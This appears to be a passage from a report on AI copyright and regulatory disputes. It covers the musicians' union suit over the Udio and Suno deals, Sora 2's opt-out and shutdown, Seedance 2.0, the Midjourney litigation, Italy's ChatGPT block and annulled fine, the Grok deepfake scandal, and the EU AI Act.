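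### Who receives the settlement money

On June 5, 2026, the American Federation of Musicians, the union for US and Canadian instrumentalists, sued Universal and Warner in New York over these deals. The union says the two companies licensed its members' recordings to Udio, and in Warner's case also to Suno, without paying or crediting the people who played on them.

The claim rests on the union's contract with the record industry. Musicians who play on an album normally receive a fee for the recording session, and the union says the contract's "new use" clause entitles them to more when the label licenses the recording for another purpose. Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reports that the labels allegedly breached the contract by not declaring which recordings the AI licences cover and by not making sure that the union members on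 them were paid.

Universal said that its artists would share in the Udio settlement and licences, but this may not help session players, who are rarely the artists named on the record. The labels settled privately, so the public cannot check how the money was divided. In the Anthropic case, a judge reviewed the payment per book and authors could object to it.

The union still has to persuade the court that AI training is a "new use" under a contract that its negotiators may not have written with AI in mind. If it succeeds, the labels will need to work out who played on each licensed recording. Warner chose the music that Suno used for v6, so it should at least know which recordings those are.

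## Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0: video generators and film studios' characters

The record labels had to search Suno's training data before they could name most of the recordings it had copied, but a film studio whose characters appear in AI videos can find evidence on social media. Darth Vader, for example, is easy to recognise, and people in the business know that Disney owns him. The studio's lawyers can also generate more examples by typing requests into the app.

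US copyright can protect a character separately from the films it appears in, if the character is distinctive and keeps recognisable traits from one work to the next. In 2015 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the Batmobile qualified. A video of Darth Vader ordering a pizza may therefore infringe Disney's copyright even if nothing like it happens in *Star Wars*.

Fair use is a weaker defence for such a video than for training. The public watches the pizza video for entertainment, as it watches the films, whereas a developer can argue that the public never saw its training copies. Studios also sell licences for toys, games and advertisements, so they can point to a lost fee without relying on a newer theory such as market dilution. Some videos would still qualify as fair use. A user has a decent parody defence if the video makes SpongeBob SquarePants mock his own cartoon, but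 a poor one if it borrows him for an unrelated joke.

A developer can reply that the user chose the character. If a court agrees, the studio has to prove secondary liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in the Cox case. The developer can also refuse prompts that name a character and check each video before the user sees it, which would reduce the number of infringing videos without retraining the model.

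The potential damages are smaller than in the training cases because far fewer works are involved. If Disney sued over 200 characters and a court counted each as one work, the maximum would be $30 million, compared with $9 billion for the recordings in the second Suno suit. A large company has little to fear from that sum and may care more about an injunction or whether the studios will ever license anything to it.

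### Sora 2 and the opt-out

OpenAI previewed its Sora video model in early 2024 and released it that December. In September 2025 it began telling talent agencies and studios that a new version would generate their characters unless they objected. *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the plan. The app would not show recognisable public figures without their permission. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said its approach was "to treat likeness and copyright distinctly," according to Music Business Worldwide.

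US copyright law does not support treating characters more loosely than faces. Copyright owners have no duty to object, and their silence does not grant a licence. In Haynes Boone's *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI's Copyright Gamble* (2025), the copyright lawyer Jason Bloom called an opt-out arrangement unusual because companies normally need explicit permission first. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, expected lawsuits "in particular cases," according to Stanford Law School's *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025).

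OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with a TikTok-like app. Users typed a description and received a short video, which they could share in a feed. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, described videos of Pikachu, Mario, and SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator. One user put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*.

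The opt-out left most of the work to the owners. *OpenAI's “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that they could not ask OpenAI to protect everything they owned, so they had to send a separate request for each character or flag individual videos. A studio can assign staff to that, but an independent cartoonist may not know the app exists. The agency WME opted out all its clients at once. According to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, other agencies told the Hollywood Reporter that OpenAI had been "purposely misleading" them by telling some rightsholders that they needed to opt out and others that they did not.

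The EU's opt-out for data mining lets a publisher address every developer with one notice on its website, whereas OpenAI's form covered one character in one company's app and concerned finished videos for the public. Even Japan, which permits training on unlicensed works, treats such videos differently from training. In October 2025 CODA, a trade group whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli, told OpenAI that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, and that letting owners object later does not remove liability.

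On October 3, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a change of policy in a post titled *Sora update #1*. He promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness," including the power to forbid any use. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. He said that many owners were excited about "interactive fan fiction" and that some unwanted videos would probably slip through.

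Altman's argument about fan fiction has some merit. Studios have long tolerated fans' drawings and stories because they keep people interested in the films. But a studio can stop tolerating them at any time, and Sora, unlike most fan work, is the product of a company that hopes to compete with TikTok. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compared Sora with early YouTube, but YouTube's users uploaded the clips, whereas OpenAI's own model made the videos on Sora.

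Altman also wrote that OpenAI had "of course spent a lot of time discussing this before launch." The company had evidently foreseen the complaints, and it could have launched with the policy it announced three days later. By then the app was at the top of Apple's App Store, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

The rule for faces also worked poorly. OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers only after their estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

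OpenAI did face a court order over a much smaller matter, the name of a feature in its app. The feature, called "cameo," let people insert themselves into videos, and Cameo, a company that sells personal messages from celebrities, sued over its trademark. In November 2025 Judge Eumi Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from using the word, and OpenAI renamed the feature. Cameo could get quick relief because it had a registered name. Earlier that year, Lee had refused music publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics, because their legal theory about training was unsettled.

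### The Disney licence and the end of Sora

Disney opted out of Sora at the start, but ten weeks later, in December 2025, it agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and take a $1 billion stake in the company. The licence also covered images made with ChatGPT, and Disney planned to show a selection of Sora videos itself, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, with no cash licence fee.

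The deal is good evidence for the launch-first strategy. OpenAI had shown that people wanted to make videos with famous characters, and Disney made a deal instead of suing, even though it was willing to go to court and was suing Midjourney at the time. Disney also got more than a small copyright owner could have expected, since few cartoonists have characters valuable enough to exchange for a share of OpenAI.

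OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the Disney deal was off and that, according to a source, no money had changed hands. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the app's last day and September 24 as the end of the service that let other companies build on Sora.

Altman's stated reason was that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power and product work on "automated researchers and companies," according to Business Today (2026). Frontier AI companies were short of processors, and video used a lot of them. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Sora cost around $1 million a day and that its users had fallen from about one million to 500,000.

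Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* puts Sora's lifetime revenue at $1.4 million to $2.1 million, or about two days' running costs. Even if OpenAI had given rightsholders half of that under the sharing plan Altman announced in October, the studios and cartoonists together would have received at most about $1 million.

Copyright complaints led OpenAI to change Sora's character policy, but it is unclear whether the new policy contributed to the app's closure. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restrictions reduced interest. Users who came to put Pikachu in a war film had less reason to stay once the app refused. Hughes Hubbard's figures show downloads falling by about 66% between November and February, but that period begins four weeks after Altman announced the change, and novelty apps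 often fade this way even without filters.

The Decoder mentions copyright problems and a fear inside OpenAI that low-quality clips would damage its brand, but gives competition from Anthropic as the decisive reason for closing Sora. The timing also makes copyright an unlikely main cause. OpenAI closed Sora three months after licensing characters from Disney, and it also dropped plans to train new video models. If copyright had been the main difficulty, OpenAI could have kept the app and limited it to Disney's characters and users' own ideas.

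### Seedance 2.0 in China and abroad

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in China on February 12, 2026. Clips made with it spread within days, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, objected almost immediately. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, complained of copying "on a massive scale" within a single day, according to *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026).

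Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. The MPA sent its own on February 20, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* reports that the MPA had examples from a single week of social media posts. The MPA asked ByteDance to list in writing, by February 27, the specific steps it had taken.

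An executive at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, had already said on February 15 that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic faces and protected characters, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). Like OpenAI, ByteDance took three days to announce a change. AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reported that on February 16, still without a judge's involvement, the company promised to "strengthen current safeguards."

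In mid-March, ByteDance paused the global launch of Seedance 2.0, and Caixin confirmed the pause with people close to the company. On March 17, US senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn asked ByteDance to shut the model down (Senator Peter Welch's office, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026).

After a short pause, ByteDance began offering Seedance 2.0 later that month to some paying users of its editing app CapCut in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), the model then reached Europe on March 28, Japan on March 31 and the United States on April 7. The American release came 54 days after the Chinese launch.

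The version in CapCut was more limited and would not make new videos from pictures or videos containing real faces. CapCut says it blocks prompts and uploads that break its rules, reviews finished clips before showing them to users, and adds an invisible watermark to each one so that it can trace copies posted elsewhere. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that it was unclear whether these measures applied when customers reached Seedance through other companies' services. ByteDance's cloud division was selling the model to businesses in more than 100 countries but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

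ByteDance has not said how much the delay cost, but it probably lost little. It kept selling Seedance in China, where it published prices for business customers on March 4, and missed only a few weeks of sales elsewhere. Judging by Sora, consumers were not yet paying much for AI video anyway. OpenAI also announced its withdrawal two weeks before Seedance reached the United States, so ByteDance entered a market that its best-known American rival was leaving. The delay could have cost more if a competitor had used it to sign up the film and advertising companies that do pay.

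On July 31, ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the length CapCut had offered with the earlier model. Seventeen days later, it signed an agreement with the MPA on safeguards for Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) quotes Rivkin praising months of "constructive engagement."

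The agreement does not settle whether ByteDance may train on films or must pay for them. The two sides also did not disclose which safeguards it requires, according to eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026). Disney's letter in February had accused ByteDance of training on its characters as well as generating them. A studio can check Seedance videos for its characters, but it cannot see the training data without suing.

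In October 2026 a judge ruled that ByteDance must face a lawsuit alleging that it scraped YouTube videos to train MagicVideo, an earlier video generator, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

### Midjourney, which kept its product and went to court

Midjourney stayed on the market without a licence from the studios. Its founder, David Holz, told Forbes in 2022 that it had not sought artists' consent because there was no way to gather a hundred million images and know where they all came from. Disney and Universal sued it in Los Angeles on June 11, 2025, over images of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Midjourney released its first video model a week later, and Warner Bros. sued in September.

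The studios' complaint listed about 150 works and put Midjourney's 2024 revenue at $300 million. Statutory damages for those works would be at most $22.5 million, less than a month's revenue, although the studios could add more works and want an injunction. The studios argued that Midjourney could block their characters because it already blocked nudity and violence. According to Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, their lawyer, David Singer, has said that they only want to stop Midjourney from copying their films and shows, not to close it.

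Midjourney says that its training is fair use, and it has tried to use the studios' own AI work against them. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some records of their use of AI for consumer-facing images and videos but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*, that Midjourney had then asked for more, such as records of whether the studios have built models for storyboards. Midjourney thinks these records would show that training on unlicensed material is normal in the film industry too.

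The request has some logic, because industry custom can affect what a judge considers fair, and a studio that trains on other people's drawings would look less convincing as a victim. But the storyboards stay inside the studio, while Midjourney sells its pictures to the public, and the studio and Midjourney could both be infringing.

Midjourney also wants every prompt that the studios typed into its service, including those that did not produce an infringing picture. If the studios' staff needed hundreds of attempts to get a good Bart Simpson, Midjourney could argue that ordinary users rarely get one, whereas success on the first attempt would strengthen the studios' case.

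In July, Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to dismiss the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, because under the Supreme Court's Cox ruling, knowing about infringement is no longer enough for liability. The studios replied that Midjourney is misreading the ruling, which still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins, the claim that the company itself copied the characters will remain.

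On September 29, 2026, the magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over its training data. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that the two sides will share the cost. Although the studios had pictures of Darth Vader when they sued, they needed more than fifteen months to get this order.

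The court has not yet ruled on fair use, and Midjourney has kept releasing models. Its refusal to change course has so far cost it mainly legal fees. OpenAI and ByteDance had more reason to compromise, because OpenAI wanted licences and ByteDance wanted to sell in the United States while senators were attacking it. Midjourney is a smaller company with one main product, and users who want pictures of famous characters may be a larger part of its business.

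### Adobe Firefly and Moonvalley

Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in March 2023, having trained it on its own stock photo library, openly licensed pictures and works whose copyright had expired. It could start quickly because the photographers who sold through the library had already accepted terms that Adobe read as allowing this, although they had not been asked about AI. Many objected that they had never expected their pictures to train a competitor. Adobe later paid them a bonus, but they could not withdraw their pictures from training.

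Firefly's marketing also understated its connection to Midjourney. About 5% of the images in Firefly's training set were AI-generated, and some of those came from Midjourney, because contributors had uploaded them to the stock library. The music labels make a similar complaint about how Suno trained v6.

Training on licensed material reduces the problem with characters. A model trained on almost no images of Spider-Man cannot draw him well from his name alone, though a user may still be able to upload a picture for it to imitate. Adobe promises some business customers that it will cover legal claims over Firefly's output.

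Adobe reported in September 2025 that its AI-first products, which include Firefly, were bringing in more than $250 million a year. That is close to Midjourney's 2024 revenue, but the figure includes sales of an assistant for PDF documents. Adobe already had millions of paying customers to sell to, which a start-up that waited for licences would not have had.

Moonvalley, a start-up that sells to filmmakers, is a closer comparison with Sora. In July 2025 it released Marey, a video model it said it had trained only on licensed footage, with subscriptions from $14.99 a month. It raised $84 million the same month, so investors will sometimes support a company that pays for its data. Marey's clips lasted five seconds, while Seedance 2.0 made 15-second clips with sound when it reached CapCut about nine months later. Length is a crude measure of quality, and licensing cannot explain the whole gap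 because video models improved quickly in those months.

Adobe has also been sued over copyright. In December 2025 the author Elizabeth Lyon filed a proposed class action alleging that Adobe had trained SlimLM, a family of small language models, on a dataset that included pirated books from Books3, a collection that Anthropic had also downloaded. The suit does not concern Firefly, but Adobe's care in choosing images evidently did not determine how another team chose its text.

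Since April 2025, Adobe has also offered image and video models from Google and OpenAI inside the Firefly app. A designer who finds Adobe's own model too weak for a job can switch to a competitor's without leaving the app, and Adobe keeps the subscription.

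## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok's image tool: regulators that can block a service

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, cut the country off from ChatGPT within about a day of announcing an order, without having to go to court first. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and forms. By comparison, the film studios suing Midjourney waited more than fifteen months for a court order requiring the company to hand over its training data.

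### The regulators' powers

A data protection authority can shut down a chatbot by banning the processing of residents' data, because the chatbot must process what users type to answer them. But the authority does not control the network, so it depends on the company to obey. A company that refuses risks a fine under the GDPR.

The GDPR also determines which authority may act. If a company's main European office is in Ireland, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads any cross-border case, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. A company with no office in the EU answers to each national authority separately.

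Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also study each year what harm its service could cause and take steps to reduce it. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

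Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, similar powers. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

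Where a ministry or telecoms regulator can order a block without a court, the block works even if the company ignores the government. But users can often get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

### The March 2023 order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview and started selling subscriptions two months later. It did not ask any European authority beforehand, and no law required it to. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened an inquiry. On March 30, its president signed an urgent order alone. The order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023).

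The order covered much more than the bug. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its algorithms. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

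The objection about legal basis was the hardest to answer. The GDPR lets a company use personal data only on one of six grounds, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. For example, OpenAI may have trained on public patient reviews that name a dentist in Bologna, but she has never agreed to that and has no contract with OpenAI. That leaves legitimate interest, and OpenAI would have to show that its interest outweighs hers.

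OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On April 11 the Garante set out its conditions in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to publish a proper notice, stop relying on a contract as its legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15. The Garante would lift the block if OpenAI met the main conditions by April 30. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

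### What changed for users

IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training. People could use the form without an account, including in EU countries that had not blocked ChatGPT.

Other problems remained. Italians had to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent, but a twelve-year-old could also click the button. OpenAI offered to erase false statements about people but said it was technically impossible to correct them. The Garante did not make it retrain or delete any model, so whatever ChatGPT had learned from the dentist's reviews stayed in it. In the same week, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training, but said it had begun this work before the Italian order.

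Some Italians lost access to ChatGPT while they were using it for work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that Italian output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half in the first two business days of the block, then recovered. They also found increased use of tools that get around blocks, which may partly explain the recovery.

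OpenAI lost four weeks of sales in Italy, where it was earning very little, and its lawyers and engineers had to meet the regulator's conditions quickly. Before the block, it had four months to attract users there. The order probably hurt OpenAI more by drawing in other regulators. In April 2023 Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, and several of them opened their own inquiries.

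### The €15 million fine and the judgment in Rome

The Garante continued its investigation after lifting the block, and on November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's challenge, lists five alleged violations in its judgment:

- OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- It had not shown that it chose a legal basis for training before it started.
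- Its privacy notices were inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign as ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) called the decision one of the most significant taken against the company. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million.

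OpenAI never had to pay the fine. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended it on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and the order for the campaign lapsed automatically while the case was pending. On March 18, 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it.

Colla held that the Garante had been entitled to open its sanction proceedings on January 26, 2024, but should have sent the file to Dublin once the Irish DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU on February 15. OpenAI had set up the subsidiary on March 24, 2023. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. According to that opinion, a case moves with the company's main office until an authority has taken a final decision.

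The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing violations. It had sent the DPC its files on those and kept its files on violations it considered finished, such as the failure to report the breach. Colla noted that the opinion says it "mainly" concerns continuing violations, which does not exclude others. She added that under the Garante's reading, judges would have to examine the merits of a violation just to find out which authority could act. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

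The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga noted after the full reasons came out in May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The judge made each side pay its own legal costs because the questions were new. Only the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, can review the judgment.

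Under this ruling, a company that launches in Europe without an office there could respond to a national investigation by opening an office in a country of its choice and having the case moved there, provided it does so before the final decision. OpenAI was probably not doing this deliberately in 2023, since it set up its Irish company six days before the Garante's first order. The DPC could still fine OpenAI for the same conduct, but three years had passed since the breach by the time of the Rome judgment.

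The judgment largely preserves regulators' power to block a service. OpenAI was challenging the fine, not the 2023 order, and Colla noted that the GDPR still allows any national authority to take urgent provisional measures. The Garante stopped ChatGPT ten days after the breach but took more than nineteen months to impose the fine, which the court overturned.

### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to alter it. Many used it to make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that at least 23,000 of the images involved children. Grok posted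 the images in public replies, so they could spread on X immediately.

Vergnolle, a law scholar, also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She argues that the company chose to remove Grok's safeguards, or not to build them, for the sake of speed and edginess.

X at first blamed users, warning in an early January statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Governments reacted within days.

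| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | January 10 | Blocked Grok |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | January 11 | Blocked Grok |
| Ofcom (UK) | January 12 | Opened an Online Safety Act case against X |
| California's attorney general | January 14 | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| The Philippines | Mid-January | Blocked Grok |
| European Commission | January 26 | Opened a DSA case against X |
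| Paris prosecutors | February 3 | Searched X's offices in a criminal investigation |
| UK Information Commissioner | February 3 | Opened a data protection investigation |
| Irish DPC | February 17 | Opened a GDPR inquiry into X |

The Garante, by contrast, did not stop Grok, although it had stopped ChatGPT. In its annual report, the Garante (2026) says it issued a formal warning to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to make deepfakes. X has its European base in Dublin, so under the one-stop shop the Irish DPC would normally lead a case against the company itself.

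### What xAI changed

X first limited image tools to paying subscribers, according to Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026). British critics called this "monetizing abuse". On January 14, X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* reports that the restriction covered all users but applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal." In early February, Reuters journalists reported that in their tests Grok still produced sexualised images of people after the journalists told it those people did not consent.

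The January 14 change came four days after the first block and two days after Ofcom opened its case. The effect of the blocks is hard to separate from that of the British government's threats, since xAI was facing both at once. All three blocking countries restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards, and none of them collected a fine.

The scandal did not deter investors. On January 6, while it was at its height, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value.

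### The cases in December 2026

As of its last update, on October 14, 2026, Ofcom was still investigating X and had not issued a provisional finding against it. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could, in certain circumstances, see pornography on X that should have been restricted. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom says the fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the part of its investigation that covered X's duties to protect children, to concentrate on illegal content.

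Ofcom (2026) also explained, in a February 3 update, that the Online Safety Act only partly covers AI chatbots. The Act was written mainly for services where people share material with one another, so Ofcom can examine what Grok posted on X but not images that the separate Grok app made for a single user.

The Commission had not decided its case by December 3, according to Vergnolle. She argues that the failure began before the scandal, because X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has filed under the DSA. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have included it even if it is a separate product from another company.

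DSA cases are slow. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and issued its preliminary findings on scam advertisements on December 3, 2026, more than two and a half years later. At the same pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in about August 2028. The Grok case may go faster because nobody disputes that child sexual abuse material is illegal. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the DSA, because if the law cannot produce a result here, it may not be able to deal with harder questions, such as disinformation.

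### Companies that waited: Bard and Meta AI

No European authority licenses chatbots under the GDPR, so a company that wants to avoid a case like Italy's can only answer the regulator's questions before it launches. Google did this in 2023 with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. It opened Bard in the US and Britain on March 21, ten days before ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, and in May extended it to about 180 countries and territories outside the EU. In June the DPC said that Google planned to launch in the EU that week but had not yet supplied a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's data and how the company will reduce them. Google postponed the launch.

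Bard reached the EU on July 13, sixteen weeks after its first release. The DPC obtained clearer notices, more control for users over how Google used their conversations, and a promise from Google to review the service and report back after three months. These changes were similar to those the Garante got from OpenAI, and no European lost a service they were already using.

Google lost time to ChatGPT in Italy, where ChatGPT was available for all but four weeks between the end of November 2022 and Bard's arrival. Google could accept the delay because it had other products and a large business to protect in Europe, but a start-up with only one product might not be able to.

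Meta waited longer to release its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe. It introduced the assistant in the US in September 2023 and expanded it to more than a dozen countries in April 2024. To prepare for Europe, it planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and in June 2024 Meta paused the training at the DPC's request. Meta called the request a setback for European innovation. It held back the assistant, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience".

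Meta AI arrived in the EU in March 2025, about eleven months after the April 2024 expansion and eighteen months after its American debut. It started as a text-only assistant that had not been trained on European users' posts. Meta resumed its training plan on May 27, 2025, four days after the Cologne appeals court refused a German consumer group's request to stop it.

During the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training. In December 2024 the Board said that legitimate interest could be a valid basis if a company met certain tests. The DPC also obtained a simpler objection form, longer notice for users and measures to remove identifying details from the data. Noyb had wanted Meta to need each user's agreement, but the result was an opt-out, so the dentist in Bologna has to find and fill in Meta's form to object, as she did with OpenAI's.

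### What the AI Act requires before release

The EU's AI Act requires companies to complete paperwork, but not to seek approval, before releasing a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Grok. Enforcement comes after release. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the content it trained on, and adopt a copyright policy that respects rightsholders' opt-outs. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

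Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce risks such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most of the providers concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

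Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers that break these rules. It can also demand access to a model or require a provider to withdraw it, but it prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The rules for high-risk systems come closer to prior approval. These systems are used in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. A start-up with software for ranking job applicants will have to manage the software's risks, check the quality of its data, allow for human oversight and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The company usually makes this assessment itself, but an independent body must also check the AI in products that already need an outside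 inspection under EU safety law.

Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The delay benefits companies that launch early, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design.

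The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits systems built for this purpose, and other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban would probably have covered Grok's image tool as it worked in early January 2026. But its protection for adults excludes realistic pictures that do not expose intimate parts, so it would not cover some of the images that caused the outcry.

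The AI Office, not a national authority, enforces the ban for AI built into very large platforms, so it would handle any new case about Grok on X. The regulation makes the platform's own DSA risk reports the starting point for assessing such a system, but X's reports will be of little help unless they begin to cover Grok. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began.

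## Character.AI: companion chatbots, teenagers and liability for harm

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but would not release it to the public. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, built it with colleagues who volunteered part of their working week. Google described it as Meena in a January 2020 paper and later renamed it LaMDA. In November 2021, De Freitas left to found Character.AI with Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the 2017 paper behind most modern language models.

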